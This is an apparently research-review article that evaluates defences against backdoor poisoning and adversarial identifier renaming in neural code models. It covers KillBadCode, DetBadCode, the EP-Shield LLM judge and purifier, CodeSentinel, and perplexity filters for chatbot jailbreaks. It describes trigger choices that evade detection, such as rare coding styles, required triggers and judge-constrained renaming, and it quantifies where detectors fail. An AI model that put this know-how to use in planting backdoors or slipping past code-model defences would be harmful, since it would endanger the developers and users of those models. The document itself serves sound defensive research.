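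This is because so many clean samples also contain `get`. If 1% of the data is poisoned and `get` appears in 61.48% of the clean samples, fewer than 2% of the samples containing `get` support the attacker's association. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with naming styles. When 60% of clean samples already contained the style used as a trigger, the average attack success rate fell below 50%.

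This shows that a very common trigger is a poor choice, but an attacker can choose one that is less common than `get` without being extremely rare. Ye and colleagues chose coding styles that appear in fewer than 10% of clean samples, such as writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`, and most of their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when 5% of the data was poisoned. They didn't test KillBadCode, but its developers acknowledge that it may do worse against such changes, which need not add any distinctive token.

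Other work also suggests that KillBadCode depends on repetition. According to *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), in most data sets it caught every sample with fixed or grammar-generated dead code. It was less effective against the paper's own attack, STAB, which varies the trigger between samples. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes poisoning that needs no trigger, because the attacker replaces secure code with a vulnerable version. Chen, Sun and colleagues report in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) that KillBadCode does not consistently remove backdoors that arise without planted triggers.

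### What DetBadCode adds

Yuan and colleagues extended KillBadCode into DetBadCode, which makes two further checks before it removes a sample. The first looks at labels. A trigger should appear unusually often with the label the attacker wants, whereas a harmless token such as `ctx` may appear about equally often with every label. For a task with two labels, DetBadCode computes

$$\text{NFR}(t) = \log\frac{P(t \mid 0)}{P(t \mid 1)}$$

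where $P(t \mid 0)$ and $P(t \mid 1)$ are the token's frequencies in samples with each label. It combines this ratio with a measure of how far the two distributions differ, and drops any token whose bias is not statistically clear.

The other check tests whether the sample needs the suspicious token. Removing `rb` from `get_credential_rb` leaves `get_credential`, which means much the same and still works as a name. DetBadCode compares the two names' vectors and uses a compiler or interpreter to check that the program is still valid. DetBadCode keeps a sample if none of its suspicious tokens can be removed in this way.

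The researchers tested DetBadCode on the three attacks that had caused the most false alarms. The figures below are averages over the four tasks.

| Attack | False alarms with KillBadCode | False alarms with DetBadCode |
|---|---|---|
| One of five tokens in names | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Renaming | 15.8% | 10.6% |

The detection rate remained 100%, and the extra checks took between 3 and 12 minutes. Most of the improvement came from the label check. On clone detection, the label check alone reduced the average false alarm rate from 13.32% to 7.14%, the other check alone reduced it only to 12.53%, and both together reduced it to 6.37%. The gains were larger on defect and clone detection, which have two labels, than on code search and repair, which don't divide so simply.

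DetBadCode did worse when a language model wrote triggers to suit each program. On Devign, it caught 94.22% of these samples but also flagged 23.52% of the clean ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added rules also create a new weakness for attackers to exploit. A trigger that the program needs would pass the second check.

### Why the sum needs many snippets

Adding up evidence across snippets helps because random variation partly cancels out. Suppose deleting a trigger lowers cross-entropy by 0.04 bits on average, but the effect varies between snippets with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a single snippet, the average effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. Averaging over $m$ independent snippets reduces the standard deviation to $0.2/\sqrt{m}$. With 500 snippets, that is about 0.009, so the 0.04-bit effect is more than four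 standard deviations above zero.

When a deployed model receives one snippet, $m = 1$. KillBadCode would then work like ONION with an n-gram model, except that it would add up the evidence from repeated occurrences of a name within the snippet. It would also select up to ten tokens from every snippet, attacked or clean, because it has no threshold for calling a snippet safe.

A defender who has already scanned the training set could use the resulting list of triggers to screen incoming code. This might help when retraining a backdoored model is too expensive. It wouldn't help against adversarial examples, which don't have to leave any trace in the training set.

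A service could also add up the evidence across many incoming snippets. This might reveal an attacker who keeps using the same trigger, though only after some of the attacks had reached the model. Adversarial names rarely recur, so combining snippets would provide little extra evidence of them.

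## Can a large language model judge naturalness better than perplexity does?

A detector given only one snippet has to decide whether each name fits its context, which perplexity measures only indirectly. Another approach, called LLM-as-a-judge, is to ask a large language model (LLM) to score how well the names fit. Mu, Xu and colleagues apply it to renaming attacks in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. Their system, EP-Shield, combines a judge that scores how natural a snippet's names are with a purifier that replaces suspect names.

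### How GPT-4 scored four attacks

The researchers first generated more than 50,000 adversarial examples by attacking CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. They kept only the examples that made the victim model make a mistake.

The experiments used four attacks. MHM repeatedly renames identifiers, choosing the changes by random sampling. WIR finds the identifiers that most affect the victim model's output and gives them random names. ALERT looks for replacements that suit the context, and Beam-Attack also considers the type of statement in which a name occurs.

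GPT-4 received each original snippet and its altered version, with instructions to judge how well each new name matched its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. It then wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 1 (very unnatural) to 5.

In one example, an attack renamed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method `copy` to `create`. GPT-4 gave the altered code a 2. `Blace` is not a word, and `create` conflicts with the `copyOf()` function that the method uses.

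The table shows how GPT-4's scores for the attacks on CodeBERT were distributed on two of the tasks.

| Task | Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | MHM | 87.09% | 12.49% | 0.35% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Clone detection | WIR | 81.36% | 17.75% | 0.80% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 45.36% | 46.68% | 5.44% | 2.25% | 0.27% |
| Clone detection | Beam-Attack | 32.06% | 53.82% | 10.74% | 2.79% | 0.59% |
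| Summarisation | MHM | 79.70% | 18.95% | 1.18% | 0.18% | 0% |
| Summarisation | WIR | 77.85% | 20.41% | 1.47% | 0.26% | 0% |
| Summarisation | ALERT | 31.13% | 44.96% | 14.34% | 8.19% | 1.38% |
| Summarisation | Beam-Attack | 19.28% | 38.02% | 24.36% | 14.96% | 3.37% |

Across all tasks and victim models, the average score was 1.16 for MHM, 1.18 for WIR, 1.94 for ALERT and 2.33 for Beam-Attack. ALERT and Beam-Attack scored highest on summarisation. This may be because an attack on summarisation only has to make the summary worse, which a mild renaming can do, while an attack on the other two tasks has to change the predicted label.

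According to the paper's abstract, more than 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are detectable. If "detectable" means a score of 1 or 2, this is true of ALERT on clone and vulnerability detection. On summarisation, the share is 70% to 76% for ALERT and 53% to 57% for Beam-Attack.

The low scores also don't show that GPT-4 can detect attacks, because it had the original snippet for comparison and the prompt called the second one adversarial. The paper reports no scores for harmless renamings presented the same way, so readers can't tell how many of those would also have received a 1 or a 2.

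### Training a smaller judge

Mu and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Let $c_o$ be the original code, $c_a$ the altered code, $I$ the instructions, $e$ GPT-4's analysis and $s$ its score. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log P(e, s \mid I, c_o, c_a)$$

so the smaller model learns to write GPT-4's explanation along with its score. Half of the examples served for training and the other half for testing. An organisation can run a model of this size itself, without sending private code to an outside company.

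Six programmers, each with at least three years' experience, also scored the test examples. The trained judge gave the same score as the programmers in 75% of cases on clone detection, 84% on vulnerability detection and 67% on summarisation. The text gives an overall rate of 65%, which is lower than all three. The scores were within one point of each other in at least 96% of cases on each task.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of the scores are low. On MHM's examples, the judge matched the programmers exactly in 86% of cases. But GPT-4 gave 75% to 97% of those examples a 1, depending on the task and victim model, so a judge that always answered 1 would match GPT-4 about as often. On ALERT's examples, a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point of GPT-4 in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 90% for the trained judge.

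The researchers also report that the scores passed a consistency check, citing a Mann-Whitney test with a p-value below 0.05. A small p-value in that test is evidence that two sets of scores differ, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the scores are consistent.

Correlation is more informative here because a judge can't score well on it by always giving the same answer. The next table shows how well several measures correlate with the programmers' scores, using the average of the Spearman, Pearson and Kendall coefficients.

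| Measure | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Trained judge | 0.68 |
| CodeBERTScore (similarity of the two versions' vectors) | 0.44 |
| Average code similarity | 0.44 |
| Edit distance between the versions | −0.44 |
| Share of tokens changed | −0.30 |
| Share of identifiers changed | −0.21 |
| CodeBLEU (overlap in wording and structure) | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | −0.03 |

Perplexity had almost no correlation with the programmers' judgments of naturalness, and even counting the changed tokens worked better. A useful perplexity score would have a clearly negative correlation, because higher perplexity should mean less natural code.

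### Why perplexity disagrees with people

One of the paper's examples is a function that turns four bytes into a floating-point number. Its parameters are `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. The attacker renamed `d` to `j` and the function `float4` to `f256`, and the victim model then summarised the function as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits".

Programmers use `j` all the time, so a language model with a short context may well assign `int j` a higher probability than `int d`, but a person sees at once that `j` breaks the series. Similarly, changing `copy` to `create` gives the method an ordinary but inaccurate name. To notice this, a detector has to compare the name with the code's behaviour. Perplexity can be low for a common name that doesn't match that behaviour, and high for a rare but accurate name such as `vatRate`.

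However, the comparison in the table isn't quite fair to perplexity, which is normally calculated from the altered code alone. The trained judge learned to score an altered snippet with the original beside it, and most of the other measures also compare the two versions.

The Java ratings by Le-Cong and colleagues show how much this can matter. The cross-entropy of the altered code alone separated unnatural changes from natural ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.40 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their relative measure raised the area to 0.55 with an n-gram model and 0.70 with the best neural model. A relative perplexity score might therefore have performed closer to the judge, but Mu and colleagues didn't test one. They also don't name the language model they used to compute perplexity.

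These correlations were computed only on attacked snippets. They show that perplexity doesn't rank attacks by how odd people find them, but they don't test whether it can tell attacked code from clean code. They are also compatible with Risse and Böhme's finding that renaming parameters raised the average cross-entropy of a whole test set, because renaming can raise the average even if each snippet's score still depends mostly on the original code.

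### What each threshold would catch

A defender can use the judge as a detector by flagging every snippet that scores at or below a chosen threshold. The researchers estimated false alarms by having the trained judge score 1,000 clean examples from each task's training set. The table combines these results with GPT-4's scores for two of the attacks on CodeBERT.

| Flag scores up to | ALERT on clone detection: caught | Clean clone-detection code flagged | Beam-Attack on summarisation: caught | Clean summarisation code flagged |
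|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.36% | 2.44% | 19.28% | 2.23% |
| 2 | 92.04% | 6.07% | 57.30% | 9.47% |
| 3 | 97.48% | 15.44% | 81.66% | 16.76% |
| 4 | 99.73% | 64.30% | 96.62% | 60.52% |

Mu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2. This looks like a good choice for ALERT on clone detection, because raising it to 3 catches only about 5 percentage points more of the attacks and more than doubles the false alarms. At 2, the judge would still wrongly flag about 6% of clean snippets. For Beam-Attack on summarisation, the same threshold misses more than 40% of attacks, and a defender who wants to catch 80% has to accept false alarms on about one in six clean snippets.

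The detection and false alarm rates come from different experiments. GPT-4 scored the attacked code alongside the original, while the smaller model scored the clean code, which had no altered version to compare. A deployed detector would also receive a single snippet. The researchers say the prompt has to change for this use, but they don't report how many attacked snippets the trained judge catches when given them without the originals.

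The detection rate could be much lower when the trained judge doesn't have the original code. GPT-4 gave a score of exactly 2 to nearly 47% of ALERT's examples on clone detection. If the trained judge scored every example one point higher than GPT-4 did, a threshold of 2 would catch 45% of them instead of 92%. An error of this size is plausible, because even when the trained judge had both versions, it matched GPT-4's score on only 45% of ALERT's examples.

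False alarms jump at a threshold of 4 because the judge considered much of the clean code good but not perfect. On clone detection, about 49% of clean examples scored 4 and only 36% scored 5. Other evidence suggests that developers' own names are often mediocre. In *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (2026), people gave existing method names average ratings of 3.53 in Java and 3.25 in Python, and they preferred the names proposed by each of the five LLMs in the study. A judge that penalised every mediocre name would therefore flag much ordinary code.

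How a judge reacts to names also depends on the model and on what it is assessing. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found that confusing names lowered LLMs' quality scores, while the rating from Sonar, a conventional code-checking tool, stayed at A. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reacted most strongly. But *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that LLMs evaluating Python code rated programs with random variable names more favourably than the originals, and that this bias grew as the names got longer. EP-Shield's prompt asks specifically about names, which should reduce this problem, but nobody has tested its judge for the same bias.

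### Replacing the suspect names

For the purifier, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the altered snippet. They asked it to find names that an attacker had probably replaced, substitute names that the original might have used, and change nothing else. They then ran the victim model on each result and discarded the repairs that failed to correct its output. This left more than 46,000 pairs of attacked and repaired code, and they used half to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for this second task.

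They compared the purifier with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model further on attacked code and had helped code2vec only a little. The table gives the share of adversarial examples across all four attacks that no longer misled the victim model.

| Task | Victim model | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 as purifier | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 89.32% | 96.73% | 98.81% |
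| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 20.82% | 97.58% | 98.22% |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 89.77% | 99.02% | 98.64% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 88.45% | 95.78% | 93.39% |
| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 87.51% | 86.06% | 87.24% |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 74.74% | 92.02% | 91.08% |
| Summarisation | CodeGPT | 65.86% | 89.76% | 89.00% |
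| Summarisation | PLBART | 80.22% | 91.01% | 89.70% |

EP-Shield beat adversarial fine-tuning in eight of the nine cases and came close to GPT-4 throughout. The abstract's improvement of up to 83.36% (actually 83.63 points) comes from CodeGPT on clone detection, where adversarial fine-tuning stopped only 15.64% of ALERT's attacks and EP-Shield stopped 99.27%. The researchers treat this as a sign that adversarial fine-tuning is unstable, but a single poor result could also mean that one training run went wrong. EP-Shield led by about 4 to 23 points in seven of the other eight cases, and the two defences were practically equal for PLBART on vulnerability detection.

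Qwen could already repair many attacked inputs before the extra training. On clone detection, it restored the right answer for 64% to 81% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack and victim model. It did worst on MHM, even though MHM's names are the easiest to recognise as odd. This is probably because a random name offers no clue to the original.

According to the paper, the researchers tested the purifier on the other half of the 46,000 pairs, all of which GPT-4 had repaired successfully. But GPT-4 scores below 100% in the results, which wouldn't happen if its column simply counted those same repairs. Its figures may come from the full set before filtering. Keeping 46,000 of 50,000 examples implies a success rate of about 92%, in line with the table.

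If so, EP-Shield's test was easier than GPT-4's. If EP-Shield would have failed on every example that GPT-4 couldn't repair, its success rate on CodeBERT would drop from 98.81% to about 96% on clone detection, and from 91.08% to about 84% on summarisation. It would still be useful, but the claim that it performs almost as well as GPT-4 would be weaker.

The paper's formula for training the purifier also lists the original code as an input, although the prompt contains only the attacked code. A purifier given the original would only need to copy its names. The floating-point example suggests that this didn't happen, since the purifier named the parameters `byte1` through `byte4` instead of restoring `a` through `d`.

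### A new attack and a new task

The researchers also tested EP-Shield against RNNS, an attack not used in training that searches for replacement names by comparing their vectors. On vulnerability detection, EP-Shield restored the right answer for 99.50% of RNNS examples with CodeBERT, 97.34% with CodeGPT and 87.32% with PLBART. Adversarial fine-tuning did so for 73.02%, 66.00% and 82.35%. This is good evidence that the purifier learned more than the patterns of the four original attacks, although RNNS also renames identifiers. The test didn't cover dead code, which the prompt doesn't allow the purifier to remove.

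Results were weaker on a new task, authorship attribution, in which the victim model has to work out who wrote a program.

| Attack | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 58.43% | 70.76% |
| ALERT | 65.38% | 76.92% |
| RNNS | 60.92% | 68.97% |

The names in a program are a clue to who wrote it, so the purifier may remove useful evidence when it replaces them with more conventional ones. Some of these differences may also be based on few examples. The two percentages for ALERT are exactly what 17 and 20 successes out of 26 would give. If that was the sample size, EP-Shield succeeded on three more programs.

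### From a flagged snippet to a correct answer

These success rates assume that the purifier receives every attacked snippet. If it runs only on snippets the judge flags, it can't repair the attacks the judge misses. With a threshold of 2 and GPT-4's scores, the judge would flag 92.04% of ALERT's examples on clone detection with CodeBERT. The purifier repaired 98.89% of them, so the complete system would stop about 91%. For Beam-Attack on summarisation, the same calculation gives about 50%. Both figures are probably optimistic because the judge would have to work without the original snippet.

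A defender could skip the judge and purify every input. No attack would reach the code model unpurified, but the purifier would also rewrite every clean program. In the floating-point example, it changed `mant` to `mantissa` and `sgn` to `sign`, although the attacker hadn't touched either name. These changes are harmless to a human reader, and the resulting summary scored slightly higher than the one for the original code. But such renaming could also make a code model that depends heavily on names change a correct answer.

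Mu and colleagues don't report how accurate the victim models are on purified clean code. If the purifier rewrites only flagged snippets, the 6.07% false-alarm rate on clone detection means that accuracy on clean code can't fall by more than about six points, even if every unnecessary rewrite causes an error. That limit doesn't apply if the purifier rewrites every snippet.

Results on ordinary text suggest that an LLM may change more of the wording when it repairs longer inputs. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses an LLM to repair attacked text and measures how much of the wording survives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were above 0.8 on three collections of short texts but 0.62 on long film reviews.

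### Other judges and a return to probabilities

Nobody appears to have published an LLM judge since EP-Shield that checks single code snippets for adversarial names. The closest system is GUARD (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which protects code generators that use a second model to write out reasoning steps first. To defend against backdoors, its judge looks for suspicious steps in that reasoning. EP-Shield's scores come from a version of GPT-4 released in late 2023, so a current model might well judge names better, with or without the original code for comparison.

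An LLM judge can also be attacked. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, warns that small changes to code can make such judges accept flawed or malicious programs. One of the remedies it proposes is to train judges on pairs of attacked and purified code, the kind of data EP-Shield's purifier was trained on. Mu and colleagues suggest that future renaming attacks could use the judge's score as a constraint, keeping only the names that the judge accepts.

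Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, go back to a language model's probabilities but try to separate a name's rarity from its fit. Their system checks code that a programming assistant retrieves from outside sources, including comments and strings as well as identifiers. A small local model computes the surprise of each token in a name twice, once with the surrounding code ($r^{\text{ctx}}$) and once without it ($r^{\text{prior}}$). The system then averages the largest values of

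$$\left| r^{\text{ctx}} - r^{\text{prior}} \right|$$

A name that is equally rare with and without the context scores close to zero. But the difference can be large whether the context makes a name less likely or more likely, so a rare name that fits well can also score high.

The score therefore only selects candidates for a second test. The system replaces each candidate with a neutral name and measures how much the local model's output probabilities change. If they change a lot, it treats the name as an attack. This test measures a name's influence rather than its naturalness, so it can catch a misleading name that looks normal. It can also flag an accurate name that the model relies on.

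On two attacks that use natural-looking changes, XOXO and ITGen, CodeSentinel achieved F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.77 for identifying the altered parts of the code. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare it with EP-Shield, so it isn't clear which finds misleading names more reliably. Unlike the EP-Shield study, theirs measured how cleaning affects code that hadn't been attacked. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell by 6.23 percentage points.

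## How many clean programs does a detector flag?

All of these detectors flag some clean code, and the defender controls how much by setting the threshold. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare attacks are and what happens to flagged programs.

### Setting the threshold

A defender can set a threshold using only clean code. The defender scores a sample of clean programs, chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the scores. For a rate of 5%, 95% of the sample scores below the threshold. With 2,000 clean snippets, the threshold lies just under the 100th-highest score.

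The sample size limits how low a false-alarm rate can be measured. Only two of 2,000 snippets lie above the 99.9% quantile, so a threshold for a 0.1% rate would depend on two unusual programs. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean snippets, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Mu and colleagues scored 1,000 clean examples per task, so their results could not have shown that the rate was below about 0.3%.

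The threshold also holds only for code that resembles the sample. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tests a perplexity filter on prompts, uses the lowest threshold that lets every original prompt through. This guarantees no false alarms on those prompts, but the filter may still flag other clean ones. The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) let through all of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023) reports that the same filter rejected an average of roughly 7% of AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions.

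The defender can instead tune the threshold on known attacks, for example by lowering it until the detector catches 90% of them. The false alarm rate then depends on how odd those attacks are. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) tuned thresholds this way on texts that mislead language models. Thresholds that discarded 80% or 90% of the nonsensical attacks also discarded few or no real texts. On two of the data sets, thresholds that discarded the same shares of more fluent attacks would have discarded around 85% to 90% of the real texts.

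A detector tuned on known attacks can also miss others. For example, a defender who had seen only MHM's random names might flag only the programs that an LLM judge gives the lowest score, and would miss most of Beam-Attack's subtler names.

### When one program in a thousand is an attack

Suppose a service receives 100,000 programs, including 100 attacks, and its detector catches 92% of attacks and flags 6.07% of clean programs. These are roughly the rates for EP-Shield's judge against ALERT on clone detection. The detector raises 92 true alarms and 6,064 false ones, so about 1.5% of its alarms are true.

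If $\pi$ is the share of programs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Half the alarms are true when $f = \pi d/(1-\pi)$, which here is about 0.09%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of attacks | True alarms per 100,000 programs | False alarms | Precision | False alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
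|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 46,000 | 3,035 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,600 | 5,767 | 44% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 920 | 6,009 | 13% | 0.93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 6,064 | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 6,069 | 0.15% | 0.009% |

The same detector looks excellent on a test set that is half attacks and nearly useless on a service where attacks are rare. Cleaning a poisoned training set is easier in this respect because up to one sample in 20 may be poisoned, the highest rate that the survey by Yang and colleagues considered realistic. The rate of one in 1,000 for a deployed model is an assumption.

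Reaching a false alarm rate of 0.09% is harder than it looks from the table, because a detector with a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked programs follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with the rates above would then catch only about 44% of attacks at that false alarm rate, and fewer than a third of its alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03%, and it would then catch about a third of attacks. EP-Shield's judge cannot be set to a rate that low, because it gave its lowest possible score to more than 2% of clean snippets.

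Most of these rates are also per snippet, but a developer may submit many functions at once. If each of 20 clean functions independently has a 6.07% chance of causing an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 71%.

### Names no model has seen

Language models assign low probability to some clean code partly because programmers keep inventing names. Allamanis and Sutton (2013), in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, collected 14,807 Java projects from GitHub and trained a model on 10,968 of them. They counted the identifiers in the remaining projects that had never appeared in the training code. Some identifiers, such as `i` and `str`, are common across projects, while others, such as `requiredSnapshotScheduling`, appear in only one. The average project introduced 56 new identifiers per 1,000 lines, or about one every 18 lines. A detector that treated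 every unseen name as suspicious would therefore often flag clean programs.

Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, found more than 11 million distinct words in a similar Java collection. More than 40% of the distinct words in new projects were missing from that vocabulary, and nearly 80% were missing from its 75,000 most frequent words. A model also has few examples of many of the names it does know, since 83% of the full vocabulary occurred ten times or fewer.

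Splitting names into pieces removes unknown words. Karampatsis and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. After 10,000 merges, the model could represent any name as a sequence of known pieces. But a name's total surprise is the sum of the surprise of its pieces, so an unusual name can still score high.

Karampatsis and colleagues examined 110 random identifiers and found that the method split typos, foreign words and some acronyms into fragments. A misspelling of "included" became `in`, `cul` and `ded`, and the banking acronym `IBAN` became `IB` and `AN`. The German name `vormerkmedienauflister` was cut into ten pieces. If each piece carried 4 bits of surprise, the name would carry 40, although a German-speaking programmer would find nothing odd about it. A detector could average over the pieces, but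 this would also lower the score of an attacker's random string. The researchers were studying vocabulary and did not record false alarms, so these examples are only likely causes of them.

Generated and minified code probably cause false alarms too. A minifier shortens the names in a JavaScript program to a letter or two so that web pages load faster, which removes most of the clues people use to understand the code. An LLM judge asked whether names are meaningful would presumably flag minified code, while a perplexity score might not, because single-letter names are common. No one seems to have measured how often detectors flag generated or minified code.

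### The vocabulary of one project

Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, point out that Java programmers often introduce a variable or private method in one part of a program, use it repeatedly there and never use it anywhere else. A language model trained on other projects will assign such a name a low probability, however often it appears in the program.

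A cache model deals with this by counting sequences in nearby code separately. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) gives the formula for combining the two sets of counts. If $h$ is the preceding context,

$$P(t \mid h, \text{cache}) = \lambda\, P_{n\text{-gram}}(t \mid h) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{cache}}(t \mid h)$$

The weight $\lambda$ shifts towards the general model when the context is rare in the cache. For example, the general model might give `vatRate` a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits of surprise, while in nearby files `vatRate` follows the same context half the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined probability is about 1/4, and the surprise drops to 2 bits.

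Hellendoorn and Devanbu extend the idea to nested levels, with separate counts for the current file, its package and the surrounding packages, and other projects, and give more weight to the more local counts. Neural models also need a way to account for locality. *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) found that a neural model's internal representations did not sufficiently capture the similarity between files in the same project. To adapt their neural model to a new project, Karampatsis and colleagues update it slightly after each sequence it processes there.

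These researchers wanted better code completion. A detector would need to exclude the snippet under test from the cache, because otherwise an attacker's name becomes predictable after its first use. The counts should come from the project's other files, and from versions that the defender trusts. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does something similar for system logs. It computes the perplexity of each entry given context from earlier entries, and treats the entry as an attack if the perplexity exceeds a threshold.

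A simpler remedy is to keep the language model and set a separate threshold for each project. Allamanis and Sutton's test projects had an average cross-entropy of 4.86 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.64 bits between projects. Suppose snippets within a project have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits (an invented figure), both kinds of variation are normally distributed, and a single threshold flags 5% of clean snippets overall. The table shows the results for different projects, including the detection rate for an attack that adds one bit per token.

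| Project's average cross-entropy | Clean snippets flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4.22 bits | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4.86 bits | 1.8% | 20% |
| 5.50 bits | 9.6% | 48% |
| 6.14 bits | 31% | 77% |

A single threshold flags too much clean code in projects with unusual code and misses nearly all attacks in projects with predictable code. With a separate threshold for each project, the detector would flag 5% of clean snippets in every project and catch about 35% of these attacks, up from 25% with the single threshold. A new project wouldn't have enough trusted code to set its own threshold. Nobody appears to have tested separate thresholds on adversarial code.

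Separate thresholds for each programming language make sense, and separate thresholds for each application area might too, because the perplexity of clean inputs can differ between them. In ordinary text, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used the same language model to measure an average perplexity of 13.3 for clean passages from HotpotQA, a general question-answering collection, and 20.1 for clean financial texts. A threshold that suited the HotpotQA passages would flag many of the financial texts.

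### Unfamiliar code and attacked code

An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the data a model was trained on. In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) built two detectors for such inputs. Their normal data were Python and Java functions from GitHub, each with a comment describing it.

COOD, the simpler detector, learns only from normal data. It trains a code model to give a function and its comment similar vectors, and treats a pair with low similarity as out-of-distribution. COOD+ also trains on out-of-distribution examples, 4% of its training data, and adds a classifier that separates them from normal pairs.

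The researchers tested four kinds of odd input:

- questions and code answers from the programming site Stack Overflow;
- functions paired with the wrong comments;
- comments with some of their words shuffled;
- functions with an artificial bug, in which one variable name replaces another that the programmer meant.

The paper sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. It reports the share of odd inputs that wrongly pass at this threshold and calls it a false positive rate. The detection rates below are 100% minus that share.

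| Odd input | COOD, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Python | COOD+, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow code | 52% | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong comment | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Shuffled comment | 15% | 13% | 93% | 91% |
| Wrong variable | 6% | 5% | 94% | 79% |

COOD flagged functions with a wrong variable hardly more often than normal ones, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.49 in both languages. But it flagged more than half of the Stack Overflow examples, which are harmless. A defender who used it to look for attacks would get a false alarm for each of those flagged examples and would usually miss a wrong variable.

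This is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, because Yan and colleagues didn't test any. The buggy functions contain a name that already occurs nearby, whereas a renaming attack usually introduces a new one. COOD also compares code with a comment instead of judging names directly. Still, a detector that recognises unfamiliar code well can be bad at finding one wrong name, so success with unfamiliar code is no evidence that it can find wrong names.

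COOD+ was much better at detecting the wrong-variable bugs, but the same procedure had generated the bugs in its training and test data, so its results don't show whether it would recognise a kind of name change it hadn't seen. A threshold tuned on known attacks has the same problem.

### How prompt filters dealt with false alarms

Early perplexity filters for chatbots raised false alarms. Some attacks get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by adding a string of strange tokens, which gives the request a very high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 such prompts and used GPT-2 to compare their perplexity with that of nearly 175,000 regular prompts. Almost 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some regular prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks.

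Many of these regular prompts were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or non-English text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity and cause many false positives.

The attack prompts were long, because each consisted of a complete request followed by the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave a classifier two features, perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with simple perplexity thresholds using the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. In terms of the counts of caught attacks (TP), missed attacks (FN) and false alarms (FP),

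$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

On machine-generated attacks, the classifier scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for a threshold of 1,000 and 87.0% for a threshold of 400. The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 4, so its score implies at most one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 regular prompts in the test set. If the threshold of 400 caught nearly all the attacks, its score implies around 250 false alarms, or about 1%. The second feature therefore reduced the false alarm rate to well below the earlier example's 0.09%.

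It worked because this attack lengthens the prompt. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of regular prompts. Length wouldn't help against renaming either, since renaming a variable barely changes a program's length. The closest equivalent for code is DetBadCode's label check, which works only on a training set.

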